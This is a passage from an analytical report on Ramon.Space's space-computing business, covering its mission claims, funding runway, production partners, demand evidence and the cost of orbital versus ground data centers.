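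That list may be where the 50 missions come from. The match could be a coincidence, and a project win means that a customer chose the chip, which may never have flown. But the two companies do claim some of the same spacecraft. Frontgrade Gaisler says the GR712RC had a role on Hayabusa2, the Japanese probe that brought back pieces of an asteroid, and Shabtai named Hayabusa2 to Ovadia as one of Ramon.Space's missions. Both can fairly take credit, since Frontgrade Gaisler supplied the processor's design and Ramon.Space made it resistant to radiation.

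Other companies build the GR712RC chip into their own equipment. The Belgian firm DELTATEC, for example, used it in three computers it designed for ESA's eSAIL satellite (Frontgrade Gaisler, 2025). From eSAIL alone, Ramon.Space could claim one mission, one satellite or three computers, even though it did not build the computers.

The larger figures fit this pattern. According to Nexithon Technologies, the company says its systems have flown on a few hundred satellites over about a decade. An unofficial copy of Ramon.Space's home page, stored in April 2026, lists "50+" missions and "100s" of computer units in space. Fifty missions can include hundreds of satellites, because a fleet may count as one mission. Shabtai's list included a NASA hurricane constellation, evidently CYGNSS, which has eight satellites. Somebody may also have misreported hundreds of units as hundreds of satellites.

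Payload's account is less plausible. It reported that Ramon.Space supplied NuComm processors to all of the roughly 50 missions, including satellites of the internet operator OneWeb. But NuComm is one of the newer products, and the 70 sets ordered for OneWeb hadn't launched. When Ramon.Space announced the order, it expected launches to start at the end of 2026, and Ynetnews' *Israeli technology to power next generation of Internet satellites* gave the same date in May 2025. Payload probably attributed the older chips' missions to NuComm.

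The company counted some missions before they had flown. Shabtai's 2021 list included Juice, which left for Jupiter in April 2023. None of these accounts names a satellite on which a complete Ramon.Space computer has operated. Operators often keep their suppliers confidential, so there may well be some, but a buyer should ask for a list of those satellites.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose each mission has the same chance p of failing because of the company's part, and the missions are independent. Then:

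chance of no failures in n missions = (1 − p)ⁿ

The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p that would make such a clean run only 5 percent likely. It is close to 3/n once n is more than about 20.

| Independent trials, no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |

So 50 missions without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6 percent. The true rate may be far lower, but 50 missions are too few to show that.

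Ramon.Space's home page lists a total of 50,000 days in space. The total probably counts missions rather than units, because it averages a believable 1,000 days across 50 missions but only 167 days across 300 units, far too short for technology that first flew in 2014. It equals 137 mission-years, which puts the upper limit at 2.2 percent a year, or about 10 percent over a five-year life.

Satellites in one fleet usually share an orbit, a software version and a batch of parts, so the few hundred satellites can't be counted as independent tests to support the 1 percent limit. If 300 satellites belonged to ten fleets, each built from a single batch, they would provide only ten independent tests for a bad batch, and the limit would go back up to 26 percent.

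The claim of "no failures" also depends on which failures the company hears about. Shabtai told Ovadia that the company sells through so many channels that "we aren't yet aware of all the missions we're part of", so it can't know that all its parts work. Even a known customer may not report a part that froze and recovered after a restart. The company also doesn't define a failure. The narrowest definition, the loss of a spacecraft because of a Ramon component, would exclude most of the faults that matter to a data center.

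The bigger problem is that the new products are different from the old ones. Tower makes the GR712RC, which has two cores, on a 180-nanometer process, while the RC64 has 64 cores and uses a 65-nanometer process. The complete computers also add memory, power supplies, circuit boards and a lot of software. The old record is good evidence that Ramon's engineers can make circuits resist radiation, but it is almost no evidence about the rest of the computer. The OneWeb satellites should provide the first large test of a complete product. If all 70 sets ran without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate for that model in that orbit would be about 4 percent, though the same caution about shared batches would apply.

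### Ingrasys and the prototype

In June 2023, Ramon.Space chose Ingrasys, which had never worked in the space industry, to manufacture its computers. Ramon.Space promised the industry's first high-volume space computing products and said the production line was "gearing up". Ran Ginosar told the Davidson Institute that the line would be in Taiwan and that his company was sharing its knowledge in return for production on preferential terms. Shabtai expected the first chips from the line "within a few months". He probably meant finished computers, since Ingrasys assembles servers and doesn't make chips.

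There is little evidence of what the production line has made, and neither Ramon.Space nor Ingrasys has published a production figure. In May 2025, when Ramon.Space was delivering its first OneWeb computers, Ynetnews noted that the company wouldn't disclose where it made them. By March 2026, Ingrasys was making Ramon.Space's product line, according to DataCenterNews Asia Pacific's *Ramon.Space & Ingrasys expand orbit data centre push* (2026).

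The two companies extended the partnership to orbital data centers that month. Ramon.Space said in its announcement that the project "will begin with prototype development and testing", although DataCenterNews Asia Pacific described the extension as a shift from prototype work to manufacturing. Ramon.Space also said that its technologies "have overcome" the core challenges, including computing performance and heat, but no company could know that about a data center before testing a prototype.

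Ramon.Space told Payload that it would fly "early samples" in 2026 and make its first launches in 2027 and 2028, with scalable infrastructure to follow by the end of the decade. By December 5, 2026, there was no public sign that a sample had flown. The company's news page had no such announcement in early September, and in late November Nexithon Technologies still described the prototype as planned for 2027. A sample could be as small as one circuit board on another company's satellite, so one may have flown unannounced, though a company raising $124 million would have had good reason to mention it.

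The third piece of the plan is a laboratory and integration center in Englewood, Colorado, which Ramon.Space announced in May 2026. SpaceWatch.Global's *Ramon.Space Expands U.S. Engineering Operations with New Denver-Area Office* (2026) reported that it will be the company's main American engineering site and that its American workforce had grown by more than 300 percent since January. Without a starting number, that could mean growth from 3 people to 13. An integration center lets engineers fit computers into satellites and test them together, which helps with nearby customers, but the site is not a second factory.

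### From thousands to millions

Ramon.Space's stated production goals have grown quickly. In 2023, Ginosar told the Davidson Institute about moving from one-off products to "tens, hundreds, or even thousands of units". In November 2026, Nexithon Technologies wrote that Ramon.Space talks about growing from thousands of units a year to tens of thousands and beyond. Nexithon doesn't quote anyone or give a source for the figures, so the thousands could be current output, existing capacity or a first target. Current output seems unlikely, because the only order with a published quantity is for 70 sets.

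The Jerusalem Post's report on the funding round describes Ramon.Space's products as "scalable enough to be produced by the millions". The newspaper doesn't attribute this description, but it is probably paraphrasing the company. The phrase describes how the computers are designed, and nobody has given it as a production target or attached a date to it.

Even tens of thousands of units a year would exceed the number of satellites launched worldwide in 2025, which was several thousand, most of them SpaceX's own. Ramon.Space could reach such volumes only by selling several units per satellite, or many units to orbital data centers that don't exist yet.

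### What Micron gets, and what it supplies

Micron already sells a radiation-tolerant flash memory chip for space, which it announced in July 2025. The chip holds 256 gigabits, or 32 gigabytes, and is the first of a planned family that includes other types of memory. It stores one bit in each cell, while flash in consumer drives usually stores three or four. Storing three or four bits requires telling apart 8 or 16 levels of charge, so a small change caused by radiation is more likely to alter the data. Storing one bit per cell is safer but reduces the chip's capacity. The imaging satellite in the downlink example records 11 terabytes a day, which would fill about 340 of these chips.

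Micron's chip overlaps somewhat with Ramon.Space's technology. If the Virtual Radiation Shield protects commercial memory as well as Ramon.Space suggests, many customers in low orbits won't need to pay for space-grade flash. The two work better together on long missions and in higher orbits, where commercial flash would produce more errors than the controller can repair.

Globes and Nexithon Technologies both describe Micron's investment as strategic, but neither reports a supply contract, reserved production or a seat on the board. Micron's only confirmed gain is a minority shareholding of unknown size. It probably also hopes to learn early what satellite computers need and to have Ramon.Space design Micron's chips into its products, which would give the chips flight heritage. Ramon.Space would benefit most from a guaranteed supply of memory, but there is no public evidence that it got one.

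### How long the money lasts

Ramon.Space doesn't publish its costs, so any estimate depends on assumptions. Suppose the staff grows steadily from 130 to 260 over the first year, and each employee costs $200,000 a year, including salary, taxes, offices and equipment.

first year = 195 people on average × $200,000 = $39 million

each later year = 260 × $200,000 = $52 million

The remaining $85 million would last another 1.6 years, for a total of 2.6 years. The table adds $15 million a year for parts, prototypes and launches, then varies the other assumptions.

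| Cost per employee | Other costs per year | Profit on sales, before these costs | $124 million lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | None | None | 2.6 years |
| $200,000 | $15 million | None | 2.0 years |
| $250,000 | $15 million | None | 1.8 years |
| $200,000 | $15 million | $20 million a year | 2.9 years |
| $150,000 | $15 million | $20 million a year | 3.9 years |

The company's past spending gives a rough check. It had raised about $56 million before this round, based on Blizovsky's reported total, nearly all of it since late 2020. Its published headcounts suggest about 450 person-years of work in that time, which would cost $90 million at $200,000 each. Either employees cost much less than $200,000 a year, or sales and grants paid for more than a third of the work. Both are plausible. Ginosar's slides mention 18 years of government funding, and the OneWeb order is substantial, worth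 $70 million according to a headline listed by Startupim. The last two rows are therefore more likely than the first three, unless the new factory work proves expensive.

In those rows, the money runs out between late 2029 and late 2030. That covers the launches planned for 2027 and 2028, even with some delay, but it may not cover a working fleet of data centers at the end of the decade. Ramon.Space will probably need much larger sales or another funding round before then.

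Slow hiring would be an early sign of delay. In 2022, CTech reported that the company had 60 employees and planned to double that within a year. It had about 70 in mid-2023 and about 80 in May 2025, and passed 120 only by November 2026. Growth has since sped up, but the last doubling took more than four years, and the company could easily miss this one. Slow hiring would delay the products, though it would also make the money last longer.

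The "early samples" are due first, by the end of December 2026. A delay of a few months would matter little if the company then published test results. The first OneWeb launches are due at about the same time, although a delay there could be due to the rocket or the satellite maker. The data center prototype has to finish vibration and vacuum tests months before launch, so it is unlikely to fly in 2027 unless Ramon.Space has completed those tests and named a rocket or host satellite by that summer.

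## Comparing the cost with a data center on Earth

Most published cost studies of orbital data centers assume that the data come from Earth, so they compare the cost with that of an ordinary data center. Ramon.Space plans to process data from space instead, but it would also need launches, solar panels and radiators, so the studies give an idea of what its data centers might cost. Its customers, however, would compare the price with that of a bigger downlink.

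### Setting up the comparison

A fair comparison covers the same amount of computing in orbit and on Earth, measured here in kilowatt-years (kW-years). One kW-year is 1 kilowatt of electricity supplied to the chips for a year. The table lists what each operator has to pay for.

| | In orbit | On Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The same chips, with spares launched in advance | The same chips, with replacements as they fail |
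| Housing | Satellite frame, thrusters and control systems | Land and building |
| Power | Solar panels and batteries | Grid connection, electrical equipment and electricity |
| Cooling | Radiators | Chillers, pumps and water |
| Delivery | Launch and insurance | Trucks |
| Communications | Laser or radio terminals and ground stations | Fiber-optic cable |
| Replacement | The whole satellite after about 5 years | Chips after about 5 years, building after about 20 |

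The operator adds up each column over the same number of years and divides the total by the kW-years the chips delivered. If a satellite planned to run for five years fails after two, only those two years count toward the kW-years.

Electricity is a small part of the cost of a data center on Earth. In *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, Kees van Berkel of Eindhoven University of Technology estimates that a 1-gigawatt (GW) data center costs $35 to $60 billion to build and about $0.9 billion a year to run, including $0.6 billion for electricity. The electrical equipment costs $14 to $18 billion up front. An orbital data center avoids both of these electrical costs, but it has to carry its own equipment for generating power.

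Ground links can add a large cost, especially for a small operator. A laser link needs a clear sky. If each station has one half the time, independently of the others, an operator needs seven stations for at least one to be clear 99 percent of the time. In *Orbital Data Centers*, Slava Turyshev of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory estimates that each station costs $5 million to $50 million, so seven would cost $35 million to $350 million. That is at most $350 per kW if satellites totaling 1 GW share the stations, but at least $35,000 per kW for a single 1 MW satellite. A small operator would do better to rent capacity on someone else's network.

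Insurance has to cover the chips as well as the satellite, because they launch on the same rocket. If a kilowatt of satellite and chips cost $50,000 and the premium were 5 percent, insurance would add $500 per kW-year over five years.

### Launch cost against the electricity bill

The launch part of the comparison needs only three numbers:

launch cost per kW-year = mass per kW × launch price per kg ÷ years of life

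As an illustration, take a satellite that weighs 20 kg for each kilowatt and lasts five years:

at $2,000 per kg: 20 × $2,000 ÷ 5 = $8,000

at $200 per kg: 20 × $200 ÷ 5 = $800

Electricity on Earth at $0.08 per kilowatt-hour costs:

8,760 hours × $0.08 ≈ $700

So at $200 per kg, launching a kilowatt costs about as much as powering it on Earth. This comparison depends as much on the satellite's mass as on the launch price. The table shows the launch cost per kW-year for several masses, again over five years.

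| Mass per kW | $3,400 per kg | $1,500 per kg | $200 per kg | $100 per kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg (Elon Musk's target) | $6,800 | $3,000 | $400 | $200 |
| 20 kg (Starlink V3) | $13,600 | $6,000 | $800 | $400 |
| 40 kg (typical in *Orbital Data Centers*) | $27,200 | $12,000 | $1,600 | $800 |
| 59 kg (heaviest in *Orbital Data Centers*) | $40,100 | $17,700 | $2,360 | $1,180 |

Van Berkel used Musk's figure of 10 kg per kW to estimate that launching 1 GW would cost $2 billion at $200 per kg. But his own figures for Starlink V3, 2,000 kg for 100 kW of solar power, work out to 20 kg per kW, which would raise the cost to $4 billion. Even 20 kg per kW is optimistic, because some of a satellite's power goes to radios, pumps and thrusters instead of chips.

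The formula also leaves out the cost of building the satellite, which may be much larger than the launch cost. Forethought puts the cost of replacing a satellite in the low millions of dollars. If replacing a 575 kg Starlink satellite costs $2 million, including launch at $1,500 per kg, then building it costs about $2,000 per kg. At 20 kg per kW, that adds $8,000 per kW-year, ten times the launch cost at $200 per kg.

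Chips can cost more than either launch or electricity. Forethought assumes chips cost $25,600 per kW, or about $5,100 per kW-year over five years. Space Insider's *Orbital AI Infrastructure* estimates that launching a 1,000-chip cluster at SpaceX's public target of $100 per kg would cost $1,600 per chip, compared with $30,000 to $40,000 for an Nvidia H100. Operators in orbit and on Earth buy the same chips, so the price of chips doesn't change the dollar gap between their costs, but it does make idle time expensive. Leaving chips idle 10% of the time wastes about $500 per kW-year, which is most of what an orbital operator saves on electricity by using sunlight.

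### Google's forecast of launch prices

In the Suncatcher paper of November 2025, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made the same comparison using a recent Starlink satellite, which weighs 575 kg and generates an estimated 28 kW. At a launch price of $3,600 per kg, launch costs $14,700 per kW-year. At $200 per kg, it costs $810 per kW-year, which is within the $570 to $3,000 that American data centers pay for power. The researchers all work for Google, which would be a large customer for cheap launches if Suncatcher succeeded.

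The paper states that this isn't a full economic analysis. It omits the cost of the chips, the satellite's construction, and the data center building on Earth. The result also depends on a satellite with very large solar panels for its mass. For a OneWeb satellite, which generates 0.8 kW and has a mass of 150 kg, launch would cost $7,500 per kW-year even at $200 per kg.

To forecast the launch price, they assumed that it falls by 20 percent each time the total mass SpaceX has launched doubles. They started from the introduction of the Falcon Heavy rocket, at about $1,800 per kg and 400 tonnes:

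price = $1,800 × 0.8^(number of doublings)

Launching another 370,000 tonnes would mean 9.9 doublings and lower the price to about $200. That would take about 1,800 flights of SpaceX's new Starship rocket, each carrying 200 tonnes, or 180 flights a year until about 2035. If 72 percent less mass were launched, the price would still fall to $300.

The prices customers pay haven't followed this curve so far. SpaceX has more than 10,000 Starlinks in orbit, all launched since Falcon Heavy's debut. Even at 260 kg each, the mass of the older model, they total 2,600 tonnes. By the formula, the price should already be below $950 per kg, but SpaceX has been raising its list prices. Google's researchers could fairly reply that prices have dropped in steps, when a new rocket entered service, and that Starship is the next step. But SpaceX can keep its savings as profit while it has little competition.

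The paper's other method uses Starship's planned specifications. If SpaceX used each vehicle ten times, a launch would cost it up to $60 per kg, and customers would pay less than $250 per kg even if SpaceX kept a 75 percent margin. Forethought estimates SpaceX's cost at $93 per kg with ten uses and $51 with 25, then treats those costs as the launch price. That assumption suits a data center owned by SpaceX, but an outside customer such as Ramon.Space would pay about $370 per kg instead of $93 if SpaceX kept the same 75 percent margin.

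### Launch prices and Starship in late 2026

SpaceX raised the list price of a Falcon 9 launch from $70 million in 2025 to $74 million in 2026, according to Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX’s Tuesday twilight Falcon 9 rocket launch sends 29 Starlink satellites*. At the 2026 price, a full load of about 23 tonnes costs $3,200 per kg. Falcon 9s that launch Starlinks carry up to 29 satellites, or about 17 tonnes, which would cost $4,400 per kg at list price.

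Contrary Research points out that a customer that doesn't fill the rocket pays more per kilogram. Launching a 5-tonne satellite alone on a Falcon 9 would cost $14,800 per kg.

Several studies use much lower figures for today's launch price. Forethought and the consulting firm BCG use $1,500 per kg, which is closer to the price of a full Falcon Heavy. The consulting firm Bain & Company uses $600 per kg, or about $14 million for a flight carrying 23 tonnes. That is less than a fifth of the list price, so Bain's figure is probably an estimate of what a launch costs SpaceX.

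Starship first reached orbit in September, when it released a batch of new Starlink satellites, according to Aviation Week's *Starship Reaches Orbit, Deploys Next-Gen Starlinks*. Jewett (2026) reported in *SpaceX Catches Starship In Landing After Orbital Flight for First Time* that on November 14 SpaceX used the launch tower to catch an upper stage returning from orbit. The booster from the same flight fell into the Gulf of Mexico and exploded, according to AsiaOne's *SpaceX's Starship soars into orbit after double catch thwarted* (2026).

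After a vehicle is caught, it must still fly again to be reused. Starship's next flight has been delayed and will use a new booster and a new upper stage, according to *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship devait marquer un tournant* (Lausson, 2026). So no upper stage has yet flown to orbit twice, while the low-cost forecasts assume that each will fly at least ten times. The heat shield is the main uncertainty, because costly repairs after every flight would cancel much of the saving.

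### What the published estimates say

The highest estimate comes from Jonny Dyer, chief executive of the satellite maker Muon Space, who said a large orbital data center costs eight to ten times as much as one on Earth at today's launch prices. The investment firm Space Capital published his remarks in August 2026 as *Orbital Data Centers: The Honest Case*. Dyer expects computing to move to orbit eventually, but he thinks launch costs must first fall about fivefold and launches must become about ten times as frequent. His unfavorable estimate is more believable because he expects the move and his company would benefit from it, but the published account gives no calculation.

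Bain is more optimistic. It estimates that 100 megawatts of computing in orbit today costs about 50 percent more per kW than on Earth, and that orbit could become cheaper by the mid-2030s. It also forecasts that the cost of launching a unit of computing, which is only part of the total cost, will fall by up to 80 percent by 2035. If launch were a fifth of the total, an 80 percent fall would reduce the total by only 16 percent.

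Bain's 50 percent figure also depends on its very low launch price of $600 per kg. Bain says 1 GW would take roughly 1,000 Falcon 9 flights. These would cost about $14 billion at that price, but $74 billion at list price. The difference of about $60 billion is more than twice what Forethought allows for the chips.

BCG concludes that data centers in orbit are unlikely to be cheaper than those on Earth. It estimates that a megawatt of capacity costs $660 to $750 million over 20 years in orbit, compared with $230 to $300 million on Earth. Over the next decade, cheaper launches and lighter satellites would lower the cost in orbit to about 1.5 times the cost on Earth if 10 percent of satellites failed, or 1.8 times if 30 percent did. In BCG's most favorable scenario, with a 5 percent failure rate, orbit still costs 1.1 times as much.

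Chips make up about half of BCG's orbital cost, or $330 to $375 million per megawatt, which is more than the total cost per megawatt on Earth. BCG must therefore assume that the orbital operator buys many more chips, or more expensive ones, for the same computing. It also writes that unprotected electronics can fail within 30 to 50 days in low orbit, whereas Google's chip kept working after a century's worth of radiation dose. If BCG's failure rates are too high, its ratio of orbital cost to Earth cost is also too high.

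Both consulting firms sell advice to companies that might invest in this industry. Independent models are easier to check because they publish more of their assumptions. Turyshev estimated that the power, cooling and building for a data center on Earth cost $10,000 to $40,000 per kW. He then calculated how much an operator could spend on building and launching a satellite before orbit became more expensive. For a satellite weighing 40 kg per kW, the limit is $250 to $1,000 per kg for construction and launch together. His benchmark for a Falcon 9 launch alone is about $3,400 per kg.

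Even that limit is generous, because it compares purchase prices without accounting for how long the facility and the satellite last. Spreading the cost of the facility on Earth over 20 years and adding $700 a year for electricity gives $1,200 to $2,700 per kW-year. For a satellite that lasts five years, this lowers the limit to between $150 and $340 per kg, ignoring interest. Some builders on Earth also spend far less than Turyshev assumed. According to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*, an early draft of the filing put the cost of two SpaceX computing clusters at $2,700 per kW, which is too low to include the chips.

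The independent model most favorable to orbit comes from Forethought, a nonprofit research group. It estimates that 1 GW over five years would cost $37.6 billion on Earth with a grid connection. Its estimate for orbit is $48.2 billion if launch costs $250 per kg and $35.0 billion if launch costs $100 per kg.

| Author | Possible interest | Cost in orbit ÷ cost on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Dyer | Runs a satellite maker | 8 to 10 today |
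| BCG | Sells advice | 2.5 to 3 today, about 1.5 in a decade |
| Bain & Company | Sells advice | 1.5 today, possibly below 1 by the mid-2030s |
| Forethought | None apparent | 1.3 at $250 per kg, 0.9 at $100 per kg |

### The case for moving Earth's computing to orbit

The main attraction is the steady sunlight of a dawn-dusk orbit. Philip Johnston, chief executive of the orbital data center company Starcloud, says in McKinsey's *The case for data centers in space* that a solar panel there produces about eight times as much energy as on Earth. Forethought puts the figure at three to five times when the comparison is with a good site on the ground. Johnston concedes that a data center in orbit is generally more expensive today.

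Satellites also avoid grid connection delays and local opposition. Connecting to the grid can take five years in many parts of the United States, and Forethought cites an industry estimate that local resistance had blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects by mid-2025. Data Center Frontier's *Cowboy Space and the Case for Orbital AI Data Centers* notes that an orbital facility has no neighbors and needs no water permit.

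These delays could make orbit worthwhile even at a higher cost. Patrick Bowen, head of the chip developer Neurophos, told the technology news site TechTarget that SpaceX only needs to be faster than builders on Earth, not cheaper. Morningstar reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing, so finishing a data center with the same revenue a year late would cost its owner $15 billion in sales.

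But a company can also avoid the grid on Earth. Forethought estimates that a data center with its own solar panels, batteries or gas turbines would cost $36.8 to $42.5 billion per GW over five years, from 2 percent less to 13 percent more than one on the grid. Musk's AI company xAI opened a site in Memphis in 122 days by generating its own power. Launch approvals also limit construction in orbit. American regulators have approved up to 145 Starship launches a year, which Forethought calculates could carry only about 0.5 GW of computing.

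Data centers on Earth have the lasting advantage that technicians can replace failed chips. One of Meta's clusters, with 16,384 chips, had 419 hardware failures in 54 days. Forethought assumes that 9 percent of chips fail each year, which leaves an orbital data center with 62 percent of its capacity after five years. Forethought therefore adds 38 percent to the cost of everything except the chips. That is probably too much, because the losses are gradual and average capacity over the five years is about 80 percent. About 25 percent more hardware would deliver the same total computing as a data center with no failures.

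Chips also become obsolete. If new chips do 20 percent more work per watt each year, a five-year-old chip does only 40 percent as much per watt as a new one. On Earth, the owner can put new chips in the old building, but in orbit the old chips stay in place even if the panels and radiators could last another ten years. Robots that swap parts could solve both this and the repair problem, but BCG thinks they are more than ten years from routine use.

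Debris is a smaller problem at first. Starlink satellites have accumulated about 27,000 satellite-years without a confirmed failure from a debris strike, according to Forethought. But SpaceX has asked to launch up to a million data center satellites, about 50 times the number of satellites now in orbit, and one collision could start others. Van Berkel is also concerned that old satellites leave aluminum oxide in the upper atmosphere when they burn up. He cites a simulation in which 10,000 tonnes a year warmed parts of the upper atmosphere by 1.5 °C. At 20 kg per kW and a five-year life, 2.5 GW of orbital computing would reach that amount.

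Some customers may accept a higher price for computing in orbit. *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from NSDPI, a national security institute at the University of Virginia, considers orbital data centers unlikely to match the cost of those on Earth in the near term, but suggests that military users might value computers physically separate from those on the ground.

### Which input changes the answer most

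A simple model makes it possible to change one assumption at a time. The starting point is a satellite of 40 kg per kW that lasts five years, with launch at $200 per kg and construction at $500 per kg, well below today's prices. The model adds 25 percent to the satellite for failed chips and uses Forethought's costs for the chips and for a grid-connected data center:

in orbit: $5,120 for chips + 40 × ($200 + $500) × 1.25 ÷ 5 = $12,120 per kW-year

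on Earth: $5,120 for chips + $2,400 for everything else = $7,520 per kW-year

Orbit then costs 1.6 times as much. The table shows how that ratio changes.

| Input | Favorable value | Ratio | Unfavorable value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch price per kg | $50 | 1.4 | $3,400 | 5.9 |
| Construction cost per kg | $130 | 1.1 | $2,000 | 3.6 |
| Mass per kW | 20 kg | 1.1 | 59 kg | 2.1 |
| Chips that fail each year | None | 1.4 | 20 percent | 1.9 |
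| Electricity on Earth, per kWh | $0.10 more | 1.4 | $0.02 less | 1.7 |

The launch price matters most today, and Forethought also says it affects the result far more than any other input. But once launch costs $200 per kg, reducing that price further helps less than making the satellite cheaper to build. For an orbital data center to match the cost of one on Earth in this model, launch and construction together would have to cost $240 per kg. With launch at $200, that leaves $40 per kg for solar panels, radiators, computers and assembly.

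This explains much of the disagreement between the estimates. With launch at $3,400 per kg and construction at $2,000, the ratio is almost 8, close to Dyer's figure. With BCG's launch price of $1,500 and the 20 kg per kW that its numbers imply, the ratio is 3. These matches don't prove much because the construction cost is an assumption, but they show that one formula can produce both estimates. If launch prices fell fivefold and nothing else changed, Dyer's ratio would still be about 4.

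Forethought gets a ratio below 1 because it assumes very cheap satellites. One of its scenarios uses 1,095 flights of 150 tonnes to launch 4 GW, which implies about 41 kg per kW. At that mass and a launch price of $100 per kg, its budget leaves at most $130 per kg to build the satellites. Mass production could lower costs a lot, especially as panels and radiators are simpler than radios, but $130 is a fifteenth of the rough cost per kg of Starlink satellites, which SpaceX already builds by the thousand.

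### When the data come from space

Turyshev considers processing data from space the strongest early use of computing in orbit and argues that the right test is how much each added kilogram and watt improves the mission. BCG also lists this processing among the uses that could justify a higher price.

The imaging satellite in the downlink example shows why. It would need another 71 minutes of ground-station time per orbit to send everything it records. At an assumed price of $5 a minute, the extra time would cost about $2 million a year. In the model above, one kilowatt of computing in orbit costs about $59,000 a year, even at today's launch and construction costs. That is eight times the cost on Earth but 3 percent of the cost of the extra ground-station time.

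A small first satellite would cost more per kilowatt than in the model. If it had the same mass per kilowatt as a OneWeb satellite, launch alone would cost about $136,000 per kW-year at $3,600 per kg, still far below $2 million. One kilowatt is also more than the job needs. The 30-watt board that found ships in satellite pictures could process all 550 of the example's scenes by running for 51 minutes of each 95-minute orbit. For a job that small, a computer on the imaging satellite itself would be cheaper than a share in an orbital data center.

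The result depends on the cost of sending data to Earth. The unsent pictures come to about 3.5 million gigabytes a year. If a relay network charged less than about 2 cents per gigabyte, sending them all would cost less than the kilowatt of computing, and the customer would keep every picture. Cheap Starship launches would lower costs for relay networks as well as orbital data centers.

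## Judging demand and competition

Processing data in orbit can cost less than sending it all to Earth, but operators may not choose Ramon.Space to do it. In The Jerusalem Post, Shabtai said "customer demand is growing quickly", but the newspaper gave no figure for orders. The company has announced one large order, for computers aboard communications satellites. Its March 2026 announcement of the data center project named a manufacturer but no customer.

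### What counts as demand

A signed order is the best evidence of demand, because the customer has to pay or break a contract. An option lets the customer buy more later but doesn't require it. A government may fund development as much to create local jobs as to obtain the product. Partners may exchange no money, and a market forecast doesn't commit anyone to buy.

A contract's headline value can be much larger than the firm order. SatNews (2023) reported an agreement worth €6.2 million for Unibap, a Swedish maker of onboard computers, to supply a European satellite constellation. The firm order was for €1.7 million, and the customer could authorize the rest in two later steps.

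| Customer or partner | What it agreed to | Value | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eutelsat, for OneWeb | 70 communications processors, with an option for more | About $70 million (estimate) | Signed order |
| Israel Space Agency | A computing payload for one mission | Not published | Selection for a mission |
| UK Space Agency | Funding to develop NuComm | Not published | Development grant |
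| ESA and NASA | Missions that use Ramon's chip technology | Not published | Chip sales, probably through other companies |
| SES | Unknown | Unknown | Secondhand report |
| Radisys | Joint development of 5G equipment | Not published | Partnership |
| Ingrasys | Manufacturing and a data center prototype | Not published | Partnership |

### The OneWeb order

Ramon.Space is supplying digital channelizers for OneWeb, an internet network of more than 540 satellites owned by the French company Eutelsat. A channelizer divides the radio signal a satellite receives into narrow channels and directs each one to an outgoing beam. OneWeb's existing analog channelizers do this with fixed circuits, while an operator can reprogram a digital one in orbit. Channelizers are a form of onboard processing, so the order shows demand for Ramon.Space's current products and not for its data center.

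The company's announcement gives no price for the contract. The Davidson Institute's *Computers Worth Tens of Millions of Dollars* estimates the contract at $70 million and revenue at about $1 million per computer. These are probably the same estimate, since the first phase covers 70 satellites.

Shabtai told the Davidson Institute that this phase would last about three years, so the contract is worth roughly $23 million a year. At $200,000 per employee, Ramon.Space's current staff of 130 costs $26 million a year, so the contract wouldn't cover the payroll even if the computers cost nothing to build. The more optimistic estimates of how long the $124 million will last assume $20 million a year in profit on sales, which would require other orders.

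A second order from Eutelsat could be much larger. Via Satellite (2025) reported that Eutelsat had ordered 100 satellites from Airbus in December 2024, and Eutelsat announced an order for another 340 in January 2026. If Ramon.Space supplied the 370 satellites not covered by its first order at the same price, it would earn $370 million, though an order that size would probably come with a discount. A second order would also be better evidence of demand than the first, because Eutelsat would have had time to test the product.

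The first order is still impressive. Eutelsat chose an outside supplier for satellites that Airbus is building, even though Airbus makes its own digital processors for communications satellites. The order is also worth about ten times as much as Unibap's entire agreement.

### Space agencies, SES and unnamed customers

The Israel Space Agency chose a Ramon.Space computer to process data on one of its missions, according to SpaceRef's *Israel Space Agency Selects Ramon.Space for Computing Payload*. Shabtai said the launch would "further validate" the company's computing in space. That suggests the agency was partly helping an Israeli supplier build a record of successful use in space, which makes the selection weaker evidence of commercial demand.

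Ramon.Space's known links to ESA and NASA come mostly from the GR712RC, which Frontgrade Gaisler sells. Ramon.Space may therefore list either agency's missions without having sold that agency anything directly.

The evidence of demand from SES, a large satellite operator based in Luxembourg, is weaker still. Nexithon Technologies wrote that Shabtai names SES as a client, but didn't report what SES had bought. It could have ordered a hundred computers or paid for a small study. The name is little evidence of demand until SES or Ramon.Space publishes a product and a quantity.

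The real order book is probably larger than the public one, because many customers, especially military ones, don't let suppliers name them. Ramon.Space has mentioned other deals, which are plausible but impossible to check. In May 2025, Shabtai told the Davidson Institute that the company had signed another agreement that week and would announce it soon. A year later, the company attributed its expansion in Colorado partly to "multiple new contracts" but didn't name the customers.

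### More satellites and more AI

Shabtai expects growth first because operators are launching more satellites and using more AI aboard them. He told Globes that SpaceX is "one of the key catalysts for this market" because it has made launches easier to buy.

The number of satellites has grown, but most new ones belong to SpaceX, which designs its own electronics. If all other operators together launched 1,000 satellites a year, and one in ten carried a $1 million computer from an outside supplier, all suppliers would share a market of 100 computers and $100 million a year. Winning a third of it would more than double Ramon.Space's estimated revenue from OneWeb, but would require only about 33 computers a year, far fewer than the tens of thousands the company talks about making.

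Planet's aircraft detection and OroraTech's fire detection show that operators want AI on their satellites, but both companies use Nvidia modules. Similar modules cost a few hundred to a few thousand dollars on Earth, before the satellite maker adds protection and testing. Ramon.Space can justify a much higher price only where a customer needs more storage, faster data handling or better resistance to radiation.

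### Mobile networks in orbit

The second argument is that mobile phone networks will merge with satellite networks, which has partly happened already. The international 5G standard has included satellites since 2022, and the American carrier T-Mobile began selling a messaging service through Starlink satellites in 2025. SpaceX also agreed that year to pay about $17 billion for radio spectrum, much of it for phone service.

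How much computing this puts in orbit depends on where the operator puts the base station, the equipment that manages the radio connection to each phone. The operator can split a 5G base station into two parts. One does the fast, repetitive work of encoding and decoding signals, and the other manages connections. The satellite can carry both parts, only the first, or neither. Each part placed on the satellite increases the processing needed onboard.

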